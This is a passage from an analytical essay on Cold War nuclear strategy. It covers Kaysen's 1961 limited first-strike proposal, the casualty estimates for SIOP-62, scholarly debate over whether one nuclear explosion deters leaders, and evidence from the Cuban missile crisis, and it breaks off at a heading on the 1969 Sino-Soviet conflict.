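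The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, expected the alert force to kill 37% of the Soviet population and the full force 54%. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, gives the 54% as 108 million of 217 million people, although 54% of 217 million is 117 million. The full force would also kill about 104 million Chinese and 2.6 million Poles. Kaysen thought the Soviet figures were too low, partly because they covered only the first 72 hours.

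The chiefs had compiled these numbers in June so that Bundy could answer questions from Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was advising Kennedy on Berlin. Acheson had also asked how much of the Soviet strategic force an attack would destroy, and the chiefs replied that a preemptive attack would severely damage 42% of it. The plan could kill half the Soviet population and still leave more than half of the Soviet Union's long-range forces in working order.

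Kaysen blamed the plan's size for this. Its bombers would arrive in large numbers and blast corridors through the air defences, giving the Soviet Union warning and time to launch its weapons before they were hit. Military planners assumed that some Soviet weapons would always be launched, and Kaysen thought their tactics would make this true. The planners estimated that at least 16 million Americans would die.

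General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the plan's simplicity. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, he argued that a large number of options would make success less certain and add to the confusion of a war.

### Fifty-five bombers

Kaysen did not think the defeat of three divisions on the German border would lead a president to carry out SIOP-62. He asked of that step, "Will the President be ready to take it?" He proposed planning a smaller first strike against only the forces that could hit the United States.

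He counted 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases and eight missile sites with two aim points each, for a total of 88 aim points. The public version of his memorandum omits a step in the next calculation, but Major William Smith included it in the summary of *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) that he wrote for Taylor two days later. The 26 staging bases could wait for a second wave, leaving 62 aim points for the first. These included 21 pairs close enough together for one bomber to hit both points within 20 minutes. Twenty-one bombers would cover the pairs and another 20 would cover the remaining points, for a total of 41. If a quarter of the aircraft failed to arrive, 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace to put 41 over their targets.

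The plan depended on surprise. The bombers would cross the border at many points, flying too low for Soviet radar to detect, and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. Kaysen ruled out missiles for the first wave because they were unreliable and inaccurate. The bombs would explode in the air to limit fallout. Kaysen estimated that under a million Soviets would die, probably not much more than 500,000, which is less than a hundredth of the toll expected from SIOP-62.

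Besides carrying out the raid, the United States would keep most of its force in reserve and tell Khrushchev that Soviet cities were safe as long as American ones were. Kaysen was trying to lower two probabilities from the earlier arithmetic, the chance that Soviet weapons would survive and the chance that anyone would order their use. He admitted that whether the effort to lower the second would work "remains a matter of speculation."

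### What might come back

Kaysen listed three uncertainties about the targets. There might be more missile sites than he had allowed for, the bombers might have moved to other bases or be in the air with bombs, and missile submarines might be at sea. He wrote that "some enemy forces could conceivably escape regardless of the skill" of the attackers. He called the 25% loss rate arbitrary. At the time, the Air Force could target only four of the eight missile sites in his count.

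Even a complete list of targets would not have guaranteed that the raid destroyed them all. The Joint Chiefs wanted 95% assurance of destroying each target that directly threatened the United States. If the raid had met that standard at each of the 62 aim points, and failures were independent, the chance of destroying all of them would have been about 4%. At 99% each, it would have been 54%. Failures would probably not have been independent, because one radar operator who saw the bombers coming could have saved much of the Soviet force. Kaysen listed this as a possible outcome.

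Kaysen put the Soviet long-range force at between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons, and used 1,644 in a worked example. (The online transcription of the example lists 30 Bison heavy bombers, but the totals work only with 80.) Destroying 99% of that force would leave 16 megatons, and he assumed that one heavy bomber carried four. "In thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill," he wrote. He estimated that a few megatons on cities could kill between 5 and 13 million Americans, because a small number of large bombs could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago.

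This range is the low end of his estimates for attacks on cities, so it applies to a raid that had nearly succeeded. He still thought there was "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success" and that the idea deserved proper study. He suggested that the alternative to the raid might be SIOP-62 rather than peace, and that plan would lead to at least 16 million American deaths.

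Schelling had already proposed an alternative in a paper that reached Kennedy in July. He recommended that any use of nuclear weapons in Europe aim to raise the risk of general war rather than to disarm the Soviet Union. He described this as "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining" (quoted in The American Prospect, 1994). Bundy noted that the paper made a "deep impression" on Kennedy.

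### Kennedy's questions

On 19 September Taylor gave Kennedy the summary of Kaysen's study. The same day, at Kennedy's request, he passed on a list of questions for General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force. Taylor seems to have drafted the questions for the president in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. Most were about control. Kennedy was concerned over his "ability to control our military effort" once a war began. He wanted to know whether he could stop the attack if the enemy surrendered, and what would happen if the alert force took off on a false alarm.

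Kaysen had also raised the problem of false alarms. If the bombers took off and turned back, they would need hours on the ground before they could go again. He feared that commanders who could not risk this delay would refuse to believe that an alarm was false once the bombers were in the air.

Kennedy also asked whether including the medium-range missiles facing Europe in the first wave would make the attack too large to achieve surprise. Kaysen had left them for the second wave, or hoped that a threat to Soviet cities would keep their crews from firing.

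Kennedy met Power the next day. According to Burr, the brief surviving record contains no discussion of a limited first strike. Power doubted the new missile estimate and warned of a Soviet surprise attack. He said that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first, once it had located the important targets. Kennedy did not comment, but he asked his military advisers how long the Soviet Union needed to launch its missiles.

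Lemnitzer answered a week later that Soviet crews on routine standby, with cold equipment and unfuelled missiles, might need up to three hours to launch, while crews on alert with fuelled missiles needed five to ten minutes. The difference was crucial to the raid because Kaysen meant it to follow a defeat on the ground in Germany, when Soviet crews were unlikely to be on routine standby. In his draft request for a fuller study, Kaysen had told planners to assume that both sides' strategic forces were on high alert.

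In October Lemnitzer replied to criticisms of SIOP-62 by calling the plan "far better than anything previously in existence." He promised more flexibility in the next plan but offered no limited first strike in the meantime. Burr points out that this left Kennedy with no military alternative to the massive attack.

### Striking compared with waiting

*Consequences of Thermonuclear War Under Various Conditions of Outbreak* (1961), an unsigned draft memorandum to the president of 28 October, gives a fuller calculation. It compares four ways in which a war might begin in the next several months. In the first, ten B-52 bombers fly through gaps in Soviet radar coverage at 500 feet, just behind a missile strike, and a larger wave follows at once. The Soviet weapons expected to survive are at most two intercontinental missiles, three heavy bombers, 45 medium bombers, five submarine-launched missiles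 and 30 medium-range missiles.

| How the war begins | American deaths if the Soviet Union attacks cities | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US surprise attack, Soviet forces not on alert | 9 million | 35 million Western Europeans |
| US attack, Soviet forces on alert | 47 million | 64 million Western Europeans |
| Soviet surprise attack that goes well | 90–115 million | 90 million Soviets, if the US retaliates against cities |
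| Soviet attack, but the US alert force gets off the ground | 95–115 million | 185 million Soviets, if the US retaliates against cities |

The figure of 9 million is based on the assumption that the surviving weapons happen to be aimed at the largest American cities. Poor targeting would probably halve it, and evacuation might halve it again. The figure of 47 million is based on the assumption that Soviet commanders would fire on warning, which the draft calls very pessimistic. But an alert enemy is more realistic in a war that grew out of fighting over Berlin.

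The draft concludes that a US first strike was "clearly preferred" to a Soviet one. Suppose a president counted only American deaths and was certain that the Soviet Union would retaliate against cities. Striking an unprepared enemy would lead to 9 million deaths, while waiting would risk 90 to 115 million, so he would strike if he thought the chance of a Soviet attack was above roughly 8 to 10%. If the enemy were on alert, the chance would have to exceed 41 to 52%.

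In 1961 there was little reason to think a Soviet attack was that likely. According to the draft, the Soviet Union was only marginally able to carry out a surprise attack with any reasonable prospect of success. This weakness made an American first strike look feasible, but it also made waiting safer. Power's argument required the Soviet Union to be weak enough to disarm and still likely to attack.

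The draft also warns of "grave risks". It considers offering Khrushchev a settlement after the first wave, which would be rational for him to accept, but adds that the United States "cannot count on the USSR being rational in such circumstances."

McNamara had meanwhile decided against trying to keep a first-strike option for later. His September draft defined a full first-strike capability as the ability to reduce Soviet retaliation to a level that would not severely damage the American population and industry. He called this "almost certainly infeasible" for the forces he was planning for 1963 to 1967. In a sudden attack, the United States had no prospect of destroying submarines at sea, or of destroying enough missiles if the Soviet Union had a large number in dispersed, protected silos. The Soviet Union could build such forces at relatively low cost. McNamara also rejected minimum deterrence.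 If deterrence failed, he wanted to be able to hit Soviet forces and limit the damage, and he thought a force suited only to destroying cities would do less to protect allies.

### Planned or only studied?

Some writers believe that Kennedy's military advisers were planning a first strike as well as calculating its effects. On 20 July 1961 the National Security Council heard its annual briefing on nuclear war from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee. The American Prospect published notes of the meeting by Colonel Howard Burris, an aide to Vice President Lyndon Johnson. According to the notes, Lemnitzer said the report assumed "a surprise attack in late 1963, preceded by a period of heightened tensions." Kennedy asked about an attack in the winter of 1962, and the CIA director, Allen Dulles, said it would be much less effective because there would be fewer missiles. The magazine took the surprise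 attack to be an American first strike, planned for the peak of American missile superiority.

The notes do not identify the attacker. The subcommittee's report depicted a Soviet surprise attack, according to excerpts published by the National Security Archive (2014), and that fits the notes better. Kennedy asked whether anyone had ever assessed the damage that a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union, which would be an odd question if he had just heard a briefing on one. He also asked how long citizens would have to stay in shelters. Some of the subcommittee's other studies did portray the United States as striking first, but the July briefing is poor evidence of a plan to do so.

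The evidence is stronger for the autumn. SIOP-62 already had an option for preemption if Washington learned that a Soviet attack was imminent, but the small raid was not an existing plan. Kaysen said in a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that it was a "back of the envelope calculation" and that he and Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official who worked on it with him, "weren't very confident" in it. He said they had wanted to see what such a plan would look like and did not think carrying it out was a good idea. McNamara later had his staff do a more careful version.

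Kaysen was less detached in 1961, when he wrote, "We should be prepared to initiate general war by our own first strike", and drafted an order for Kennedy to sign that asked for a progress report by 25 September. Two White House colleagues, Marcus Raskin and Theodore Sorensen, were critical at the time. In the interview, Kaysen accepted that a government is more likely to do something it has planned for, but replied that having only a plan for an enormous strike might make an enormous strike more likely. It is probably most accurate to say that he proposed a contingency plan, the military did not adopt it, and no record shows Kennedy deciding for or against it.

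### Why there was no strike

Kennedy never had to decide, because the Soviet Union did not cut off Western access to Berlin. Khrushchev withdrew his deadline on 17 October. But three days later Kennedy wrote to General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, setting out his preferred sequence of actions in case the Soviet Union ended Western rights in the city. If Soviet troops had closed the roads and beaten an allied force sent to open them, Kennedy would have faced the choice that Kaysen described. His restraint in 1961 cannot show what he would have done in that case.

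Moral aversion may also have held Kennedy back. Bundy remembered him saying "And we call ourselves the human race" after a briefing on nuclear war that summer, though other accounts put the remark earlier or later in the year. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wrote in memoirs quoted in The American Prospect that he would have had no part in ordering a first strike, except perhaps if the Soviet Union had invaded Western Europe with large conventional forces. Men who felt this way might have refused to kill half a million Russians over access to Berlin even if the Soviet Union could not have retaliated.

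Fear of retaliation was certainly present. Sorensen wrote in 1965 that the July briefing had confirmed to Kennedy that even a surprise missile attack would bring a devastating reply that neither country could accept. The American Prospect objects that this was not yet true in 1961. Kennedy may still have believed it, and that belief would have been enough to deter him.

Kaysen and the October draft both weigh millions of American deaths against other possible losses, and neither rejects a first strike just because one bomb might get through. Bundy would have expected this of analysts. But Kennedy was silent on Power's advice and on Kaysen's raid plan, so it is impossible to confirm that he saw the matter differently.

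Europe complicates the test further. The threat to the American homeland in 1961 came close to the case of a few weapons that might survive, but the threat to Western Europe did not. In the October draft, even a successful surprise attack leaves the Soviets enough missiles and bombers to deliver 45 bombs of about two megatons each on Western Europe. An American president who cared about his allies therefore faced probable retaliation on a huge scale, which believers in assured destruction would also have thought enough to deter him.

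## Would every leader find one nuclear explosion unacceptable?

The records of 1961 do not settle how Kennedy would have weighed the loss of one American city. Leaders rarely say how much nuclear damage they would accept, so writers have looked for indirect evidence in what governments buy, the history of bombed cities, and surveys.

### What the United States pays to avoid one bomb

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what consumers want from what they buy. Boyd applied the idea to American security policy. The United States has helped install radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union, and has about 1,400 more at its own ports. It has paid to secure plutonium and uranium abroad, and it invaded Iraq partly because it feared an Iraqi bomb. In the long debate over missile defence, supporters said that anyone with a single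 missile could threaten the country, and opponents said that no responsible leader would risk a city by relying on the system. Both sides assumed that losing one city would be intolerable.

American nuclear forces suggest a different attitude. They include very accurate missiles, stealth bombers and satellites for tracking mobile launchers, and Boyd cites RAND analysts who could explain the forces' size and readiness only as a means of striking Russian or Chinese forces first. Such a strike would risk retaliation many times worse than a terrorist bomb. Boyd concludes that one of the two attitudes must be insincere. He thinks the fear is real, and that American leaders keep offensive forces they should be too afraid to use.

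But the two attitudes are compatible. Suppose a leader puts the loss of a city at 100 and the cost of the detectors at 1. If the detectors lower the chance of a terrorist bomb by two percentage points, they prevent an expected loss of 2 and are worth buying. If a first strike carried a 2% chance of losing one city, the same leader would accept that risk for any gain above about 2. Buying the detectors shows that the leader values a city far more than the detectors, but not whether the leader values it more than victory in a war for the country's survival.

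Boyd replies to this objection that it "strains credulity" to think one person could hold such different attitudes. But people can easily hold both, as when a parent who fits locks on the upstairs windows may still drop a child out of one if the house is on fire. Boyd later accepts that striking first when an attack is imminent doesn't take much tolerance for risk, because some damage is coming anyway. The frightened leader in the earlier arithmetic, who accepted a 21% chance of retaliation, is in this position.

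Boyd attributes the size of the Cold War stockpiles largely to rivalry between the armed services, political posturing and inertia. If he is right, the stockpiles are weak evidence of what any president would risk, and there is no contradiction to explain. Spending on detectors may have had political causes too. Boyd also writes that a handful of Soviet missiles was enough to discourage Kennedy in 1961, a stronger claim than the records support.

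Boyd's evidence does support the narrower conclusion that American leaders would probably refuse even a small risk of losing a city for a modest gain. Most disputes between states offer no more than that. However, the invasion of Iraq shows that the same fear can also lead to war, since a government that cannot tolerate one bomb in an enemy's hands has a reason to attack before the enemy gets it.

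### Retaliation months later

Boyd's second argument is about what counts as disarming an enemy. American officials worry that terrorists could smuggle a nuclear weapon into a port. A government could do the same after suffering a first strike. It could spend weeks or months preparing a stored warhead, then send it across the ocean in a pleasure boat, as the former Pentagon official Jan Lodal suggested.

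The victim might not even need a surviving warhead. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Boyd puts China's stock of weapons-grade plutonium at about 1.8 tons, enough for more than 200 bombs. An attacker who destroyed every Chinese missile, bomber and submarine would still have to find nearly all of this material to be safe. Even Wohlstetter, who had dismissed Rovere's ten bombs and ten bombers, later took a similar view of material ready for assembly. He and two co-authors wrote that if a state losing a conventional war had the plutonium and the means to make a weapon from it, its enemy would face a government that "to all practical effect had nuclear weapons."

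This adds a doubt that better targeting cannot easily remove, though the chance of retaliation may be small. The victim would have to build and deliver a bomb after losing many of its factories, engineers and officials, while the attacker searched every ship. Boyd grants that the bomb could be intercepted but thinks the United States could not keep up such a search for long. An attacker could also use the delay to occupy the country or bargain with whoever now governed it.

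The attacker could also threaten something worse. If a first strike hits only military targets, the victim's leaders may hold back from retaliating in order to save their cities. South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, debated a version of this problem. It planned to reveal the weapons in stages if Soviet-backed forces threatened to invade, and finally to threaten to use them on the battlefield. Officials could not agree on what to do if the threat failed. One thought it would then be better to "throw in the towel", since using the bombs would be suicidal and would give the Soviet Union an excuse to reply in kind.

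Boyd answers, much as Waltz did, that no attacker could count on such good sense from a country it had just bombed. That is fair, but the argument depends on the attacker being extremely cautious while the victim may be reckless. The reckless government may instead be the one considering the first strike.

### Whose preferences?

Boyd wrote about American leaders, and Stansfield Turner, an admiral and former director of the CIA, extended the argument to leaders of other countries. Turner's *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the Twenty-first Century* (2001) proposed that about two hundred warheads would be enough for deterrence and retaliation. In a talk with the same title that February, he imagined a president announcing that he had destroyed the Russian nuclear threat and that "all I've lost is New York City." Turner did not believe the public would accept this as a victory, and he concluded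 that the threat of one detonation deters the United States.

In an article replying to Turner, Barnett accused him of mirror-imaging, the analyst's error of assuming that others think as one does. Barnett found this a curious mistake for a former head of the CIA. He agreed that a few nuclear explosions would be the worst disaster in American history, but he saw no evidence that every adversary would feel the same about its own country.

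The charge is a little unfair to Turner's talk. He said that China and Russia had a different psychology and that "maybe they would accept more," but he still held that a modest number of detonations would deter any nation. He offered no evidence about any particular government. Boyd tries to supply some by quoting the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam, who wrote that one bomb on one city was now recognized as unacceptable, and the Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang, who thought a counter-attack on one or two big American cities would make an attacker hesitate. Two other Indian analysts put the number of cities needed to deter China at three and five. These writers are mostly estimating what somebody else would find unacceptable, so an Indian estimate of China's threshold and a Chinese estimate of America's are open to the same objection as Turner's guess.

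Barnett's own evidence includes Germany and Japan, which fought on through devastating air raids in the Second World War. Barnett also cites the 1918 Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, under which Soviet Russia lost 34% of its population, 54% of its industry and 89% of its coal mines. These losses exceeded McNamara's standard for assured destruction. But the people lost were still alive under other rulers, and the Bolsheviks gave up the territory to keep the rest of the country. The treaty gives Barnett some support because it shows that a regime may sacrifice a great deal to survive, but it does not show how a government would regard the deaths of a third of its people.

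Barnett also named living leaders he had doubts about. Muammar Qadhafi had said that if Libya had possessed missiles able to reach New York, it would have fired them during the American air raid of 1986. But Qadhafi then recommended building such a force so that others would "no longer think about an attack", which is close to Waltz's reasoning. Saddam Hussein was another of Barnett's examples, but the same article later raises the possibility that nuclear weapons kept him from using chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. If so, he was deterred by one of the largest arsenals in the world, and we can't tell from this case whether a few bombs would have been enough.

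Barnett argued that nobody could know whether any of these men would accept a nuclear explosion, and that a mistake would be catastrophic. This is a good reason for a government to keep more than a minimal force, but it does not show how leaders would behave.

### Cities and surrender

The German and Japanese cases are part of a larger argument in Wilson's *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). Wilson argues that nuclear deterrence rests on the belief that threatening cities gives decisive leverage, and that history contradicts it. Genghis Khan destroyed one city after another in the Khwarazmian Empire in 1220, but others were still resisting three years later. The Thirty Years War continued for seventeen years after Magdeburg was burned in 1631. Paraguay's leaders fought on in the war of 1865 to 1870 even as the country lost some 58% of its civilians.

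Wilson argues, with a growing number of historians, that the Soviet declaration of war did more than the bombing of Hiroshima to bring about Japan's surrender. American bombers had already attacked 66 Japanese cities in 1945. The first great raid on Tokyo killed an estimated 120,000 people, yet the historian Richard Frank found only two documented occasions when any of Japan's six top leaders mentioned the bombing campaign. Wilson rejects the objection that nuclear weapons are different, arguing that the means used to destroy a city don't matter.

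Culp's *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"* (2012) is a detailed reply to Wilson's 2008 essay, and both appeared in the Nonproliferation Review. Culp objected that Wilson had confused refusing to surrender after losing a city with starting a war in which one expects to lose it. By the time a government considers surrender, it has suffered losses that it wants to justify and has learned a good deal about its enemy. Surrender may also mean occupation or worse. A government at peace can avoid all of this by not starting a war.

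Culp illustrates the difference by imagining a nuclear attack immediately after Pearl Harbor that killed about 700,000 people at once, a tenth of greater Tokyo's population. Japan's leaders might have reacted very differently than they did in 1945, when the country had already lost more than a million soldiers and the fire raids killed between 150,000 and 250,000 people over five months. Culp admits that an imagined case cannot disprove Wilson's claim.

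Wilson had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that terrorists attack civilians in peacetime and rarely get what they want. He cited a study by Max Abrahms of 28 terrorist groups, which achieved their stated aims only 7% of the time, and never when they mainly attacked civilians. Culp answers that terrorists kill people to obtain concessions, whereas a deterrent threat, if it works, does so before anyone has died. Wilson's better reply is that peacetime covers many states of mind, including the war fever of August 1914 and the fury in the United States after 11 September 2001. A government in such a mood may be more willing to accept losses than it was a month before.

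Culp is right on the main point. Most of Wilson's cases concern people who were already at war and had no easy way out, so they are poor evidence about how a secure leader would decide whether to start a war. They are much better evidence about leaders who think that war or ruin is coming anyway.

Culp's criticism of the older cases also raises a problem for deterrence. Culp points out that the Khwarazmian ruler had no bond with the people of the cities that Genghis Khan destroyed, and fled west as soon as the Mongols appeared. The foreign kings who kept the Thirty Years War going also had little reason to care about the dead of Magdeburg. This explains why destroying the cities had so little effect on these rulers, but it also means that a threat to destroy the cities might not have deterred them.

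### What "rational" has to mean

Existential deterrence is usually a claim about rational leaders. In decision theory, a rational leader chooses the means that best serve his ends, given what he believes, whatever those ends are. A ruler who cares mainly about staying in power, and who expects to survive in a bunker, can rationally accept the loss of a city he cares little about. If he thinks the loss is only four times as bad as the gain is good, the gamble is worth taking for him when he puts the chance of retaliation below 20%.

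Defenders of the claim could define "rational" to include certain values, so that no rational leader would trade a city for a political prize. The claim would then be true by definition, but it would be useless for prediction because any leader who made the trade would count as irrational. To predict what leaders will do, defenders would have to use the ordinary definition of rationality and add a separate factual claim that those leaders value their cities highly.

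According to Culp, some officials in the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations doubted that claim, believing that certain leaders could be deterred only by threats to their own lives. Both administrations studied nuclear weapons that could reach deeply buried bunkers, where such a leader might shelter while his country was destroyed. Bundy had a different kind of threat in mind, and a crude bomb delivered by boat could not reach a leader in such a bunker. But rulers who care little for their subjects may still care about their palaces, armies and sources of revenue, many of which are in cities.

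A ruler who faces overthrow is harder to deter. The earlier formula for a frightened leader applies to him if q stands for his chance of losing power by waiting, instead of the chance of an enemy attack. Suppose he considers overthrow as bad as retaliation, believes a successful strike would save him, and puts his chance of falling at 50% if he does nothing. With the same gain and loss as before (G = 1, L = 99), he would attack if the chance of retaliation were below 50.5%. Prospect theory suggests that he might accept an even higher chance. Attacking a nuclear power will seldom help a ruler keep his position, but the calculation applies as long as he believes it would.

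A leader who finds one nuclear explosion unacceptable may still attack if he wrongly believes there will be no retaliation. Boyd quotes two Chinese analysts, Li Bin and Nie Hongyi, who feared that American leaders might have such "blind confidence" in their ability to destroy China's long-range weapons. Boyd adds that foreign governments could make the opposite mistake. If they take American speeches about nuclear terrorism at face value, they may conclude that one bomb makes them safe and ignore a serious American threat.

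### What people say they would risk

Surveys can test the claim more directly, because researchers can vary the chance of retaliation and see whether the answers change. Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?*, gave a representative sample of 3,000 Americans a fictional news article. In it, North Korea had resumed testing a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the continental United States, and Washington was considering a large preventive air strike. The researchers told each group something different about what the strike would involve.

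One group read that a conventional strike had a 90% chance of success. If it failed, North Korea could retaliate only against South Korea and the American troops there, killing up to 13,500 Americans and 305,000 South Koreans. A second group read the same scenario, except that the 10% chance of retaliation also covered three American cities, where another 300,000 people would die. A third group read that the chance of success was 50%.

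In every version of the preventive strike, most people preferred not to launch it. But the added 10% risk to three American cities did not lower support, which rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. When the chance of success fell from 90% to 50%, preference for the strike dropped from 41% to 23%. That drop is hard to interpret, because a strike that is more likely to fail is less attractive even apart from the greater danger.

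The comparison between the first two groups is the cleaner test, and it counts against existential deterrence. But mentioning American cities may have made North Korea seem more threatening, so that fear of retaliation and fear of waiting cancelled out. One respondent gave this reason, writing that the alternative to a 10% risk was a "100 percent chance of future attack." Others wrote as if the strike were certain to work. The researchers suggest that some people treat a 90% chance as a sure thing, which would be dangerous if a president did it.

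Many respondents misjudged the odds of success. When the article gave no estimate, a third thought a conventional strike had at least a 75% chance of destroying all of North Korea's nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has said there is "no conceivable way" to do this from the air, because nobody knows where all the weapons are.

People already at war accept larger risks. In July 2022, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon asked 1,160 Ukrainians to choose between strategies for fighting Russia (*At any cost*, 2024). They repeated the study with 2,580 people in the winter of 2024–25 (*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, 2026). The strategies in each pair differed at random in the territory Ukraine would give up, its future government, the number of deaths and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike. For half of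 the later sample, that risk ranged from 5% to 45%.

Respondents were about 31 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it ended with a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv, and about 12 points less likely if it conceded Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk. Even the highest nuclear risk had a smaller effect than either of these concessions, and raising the risk from 15% to 45% made respondents only 4 points less likely to choose a strategy. They still cared about the danger, and they gave much more weight to harms and risks when two strategies led to the same political and territorial result.

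This strongly supports the objection to Boyd that people will run risks they would refuse in peacetime to protect vital interests. It is less directly relevant to a first strike, since the Ukrainians were deciding whether to keep resisting an invader, and they might have lost their independence if they gave in.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to leaders. Respondents answer within a few minutes, with no advisers and no responsibility for the result. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* also suggests that the structure of the questions may explain some of the hawkish answers in this research. But Turner's test was whether the American public would accept the loss of New York, so the opinions of ordinary Americans are relevant to his version of the claim. There is also some evidence that public opinion influences leaders. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026),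 which reports a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, cites studies in which political and military leaders responded to public views on the use of force, including nuclear strikes.

Public opinion might not restrain a leader who had already decided to attack. In the North Korean survey, 33% preferred a nuclear first strike that would kill 15,000 North Koreans, but 50% said they would approve if the president ordered it. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) criticized headlines for obscuring this distinction and stressed that the majority wanted no strike. A president would probably find most of the public opposed beforehand, but could expect half to approve once the strike was ordered, at least until the losses became known.

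The Cuban missile crisis offers better evidence than any survey of how a president's advisers reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes a history by James Blight and David Welch, who found that Kennedy's more hawkish advisers favoured whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, "whether or not it ran a small risk of disaster." The doves focused on the chance of escalation to nuclear war. Both groups faced the same Soviet arsenal, but only the doves reasoned as Bundy thought political leaders would.

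## Does nuclear superiority help a state prevail in a crisis?

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had a far larger nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union. If a lead in weapons ever helps a state get its way, it should have helped then. People who cite existential deterrence in favour of small arsenals usually think a lead does not help, because they believe that numbers make no difference beyond a small force and that a possible nuclear reply cancels the stronger side's power to coerce. There is more history for testing these two beliefs than for testing claims about disarming strikes, because nuclear-armed states have quarrelled with each other many times but governments have rarely come close to ordering such a strike.

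In the best-known recent case for superiority, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argued that a state with a larger arsenal than its opponent will run greater risks in a crisis and so tends to win it. Christopher Preble and Lucas Ruiz of the Stimson Center replied in April 2026, mainly to his later book, that both the logic and the history are wrong. They look most closely at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Soviet-Chinese border conflict of 1969, in both of which one side had overwhelming nuclear superiority.

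### Cuba, October 1962

McNamara later said that in 1962 the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. Preble and Ruiz give a Soviet figure of about 3,350, but that is an estimate of the whole stockpile, and most of those weapons could not reach the United States. Missiles in Cuba could reach it, and about 158 Soviet nuclear warheads were on the island when the American blockade began, though only six to eight of the medium-range missiles were operational.

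On 16 October, the first day of the crisis, Bundy asked how much the missiles changed the balance. McNamara answered that the Joint Chiefs thought the change was substantial, but that he saw no change at all. Kennedy leaned towards McNamara's view. "What difference does it make?" he asked, since the Soviet Union could already blow up the United States. The remark suggests that Kennedy saw little military value in adding weapons to a force that could already reach American cities, but it does not show whether he thought the American lead would make Khrushchev give way.

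After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me." No other remark by a sitting president comes as close to Bundy's position. Still, Kennedy had blockaded the island and prepared to bomb and invade it while those missiles were there. They made him cautious, but he was not willing to leave them in place.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied the first transcripts of these meetings in a 1985 article, "The Influence of Nuclear Weapons in the Cuban Missile Crisis". He found no sign that Kennedy and his advisers had compared the two arsenals and concluded from the comparison that they could be tough. They would probably have made the same choices even if the balance had been rather different. But when American strategic forces went on high alert, the Soviet Union made no comparable preparations. Trachtenberg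 concluded that inferiority had deeply affected Soviet leaders, although superiority had done little to embolden the Americans.

This poses a problem for both camps. If he was right, the balance influenced the crisis through the weaker side's fears, and looking for confident talk among the Americans would miss the effect. But he had almost no Soviet documents and had to infer what Moscow feared from what its forces did. A government might also keep its forces off alert simply because it did not want a war.

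The crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that the American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. Kennedy had told his advisers on 27 October that exchanging the Turkish missiles for the Cuban ones would strike any rational person as "a very fair trade". Bundy, who later gave existential deterrence its name, argued that day for keeping the few obsolete missiles in Turkey because America's allies would otherwise lose faith in its guarantees. He later regretted keeping the assurance secret, because the secrecy had led others to conclude "that it had been enough to stand firm."

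Preble and Ruiz go too far when they present the trade as Kennedy overruling his entire national security staff and write that neither Rusk nor Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, knew of it. According to Bundy's own history, Rusk proposed the private assurance to a small group that included McNamara and Bundy. The claim about Dillon is better supported. Dillon, one of the main witnesses for the view that nuclear superiority mattered, said that American nuclear preponderance was "what made the Russians back off", but he did not fully know the terms of the outcome he was explaining.

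Other veterans of the crisis disagreed with Dillon. In 1982 Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and three colleagues wrote in Time magazine that nuclear superiority had not been decisive, and gave more credit to American conventional forces in the Caribbean. Kroenig discounts their essay because they were former Democratic officials writing against Ronald Reagan's military build-up. That suspicion is reasonable, but Preble and Ruiz point out that he does not apply it to Dillon, a Republican, and that he does not directly use the recordings from 1962.

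The essay points out that the United States could have won a conventional battle around Cuba, so Khrushchev had reason to retreat whatever he thought of the nuclear balance. Better testimony would not remove this problem. In the Berlin crisis a year earlier, the American nuclear lead was just as large, but the Soviet Union had the stronger local army. Khrushchev dropped his deadline, but the Wall stayed up. The contrast suggests that local forces mattered a good deal, though two crises are too few to measure how much.

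American nuclear superiority may also have helped to cause the Cuban missile crisis, so any assessment of its value there should include that possible harm. In interviews used by Lebow and Stein (1995) in *Deterrence and the Cold War*, Soviet officials recalled that the American build-up, the missiles in Turkey and American boasts of superiority had made them feel increasingly insecure. Khrushchev had provoked much of this himself with nuclear threats and false claims that he was ahead. He and Kennedy each meant to strengthen deterrence but alarmed the other instead. Once the crisis began, Lebow and Stein argue, fear of war moved both men towards compromise.

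The risk of war also depended on people other than the two leaders. On 27 October, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. By Preble and Ruiz's account, its captain thought war had started and ordered the launch of a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused to consent. Schelling thought this kind of loss of control could make a threat believable. The captain's decision did not depend on which country had more warheads.

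### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

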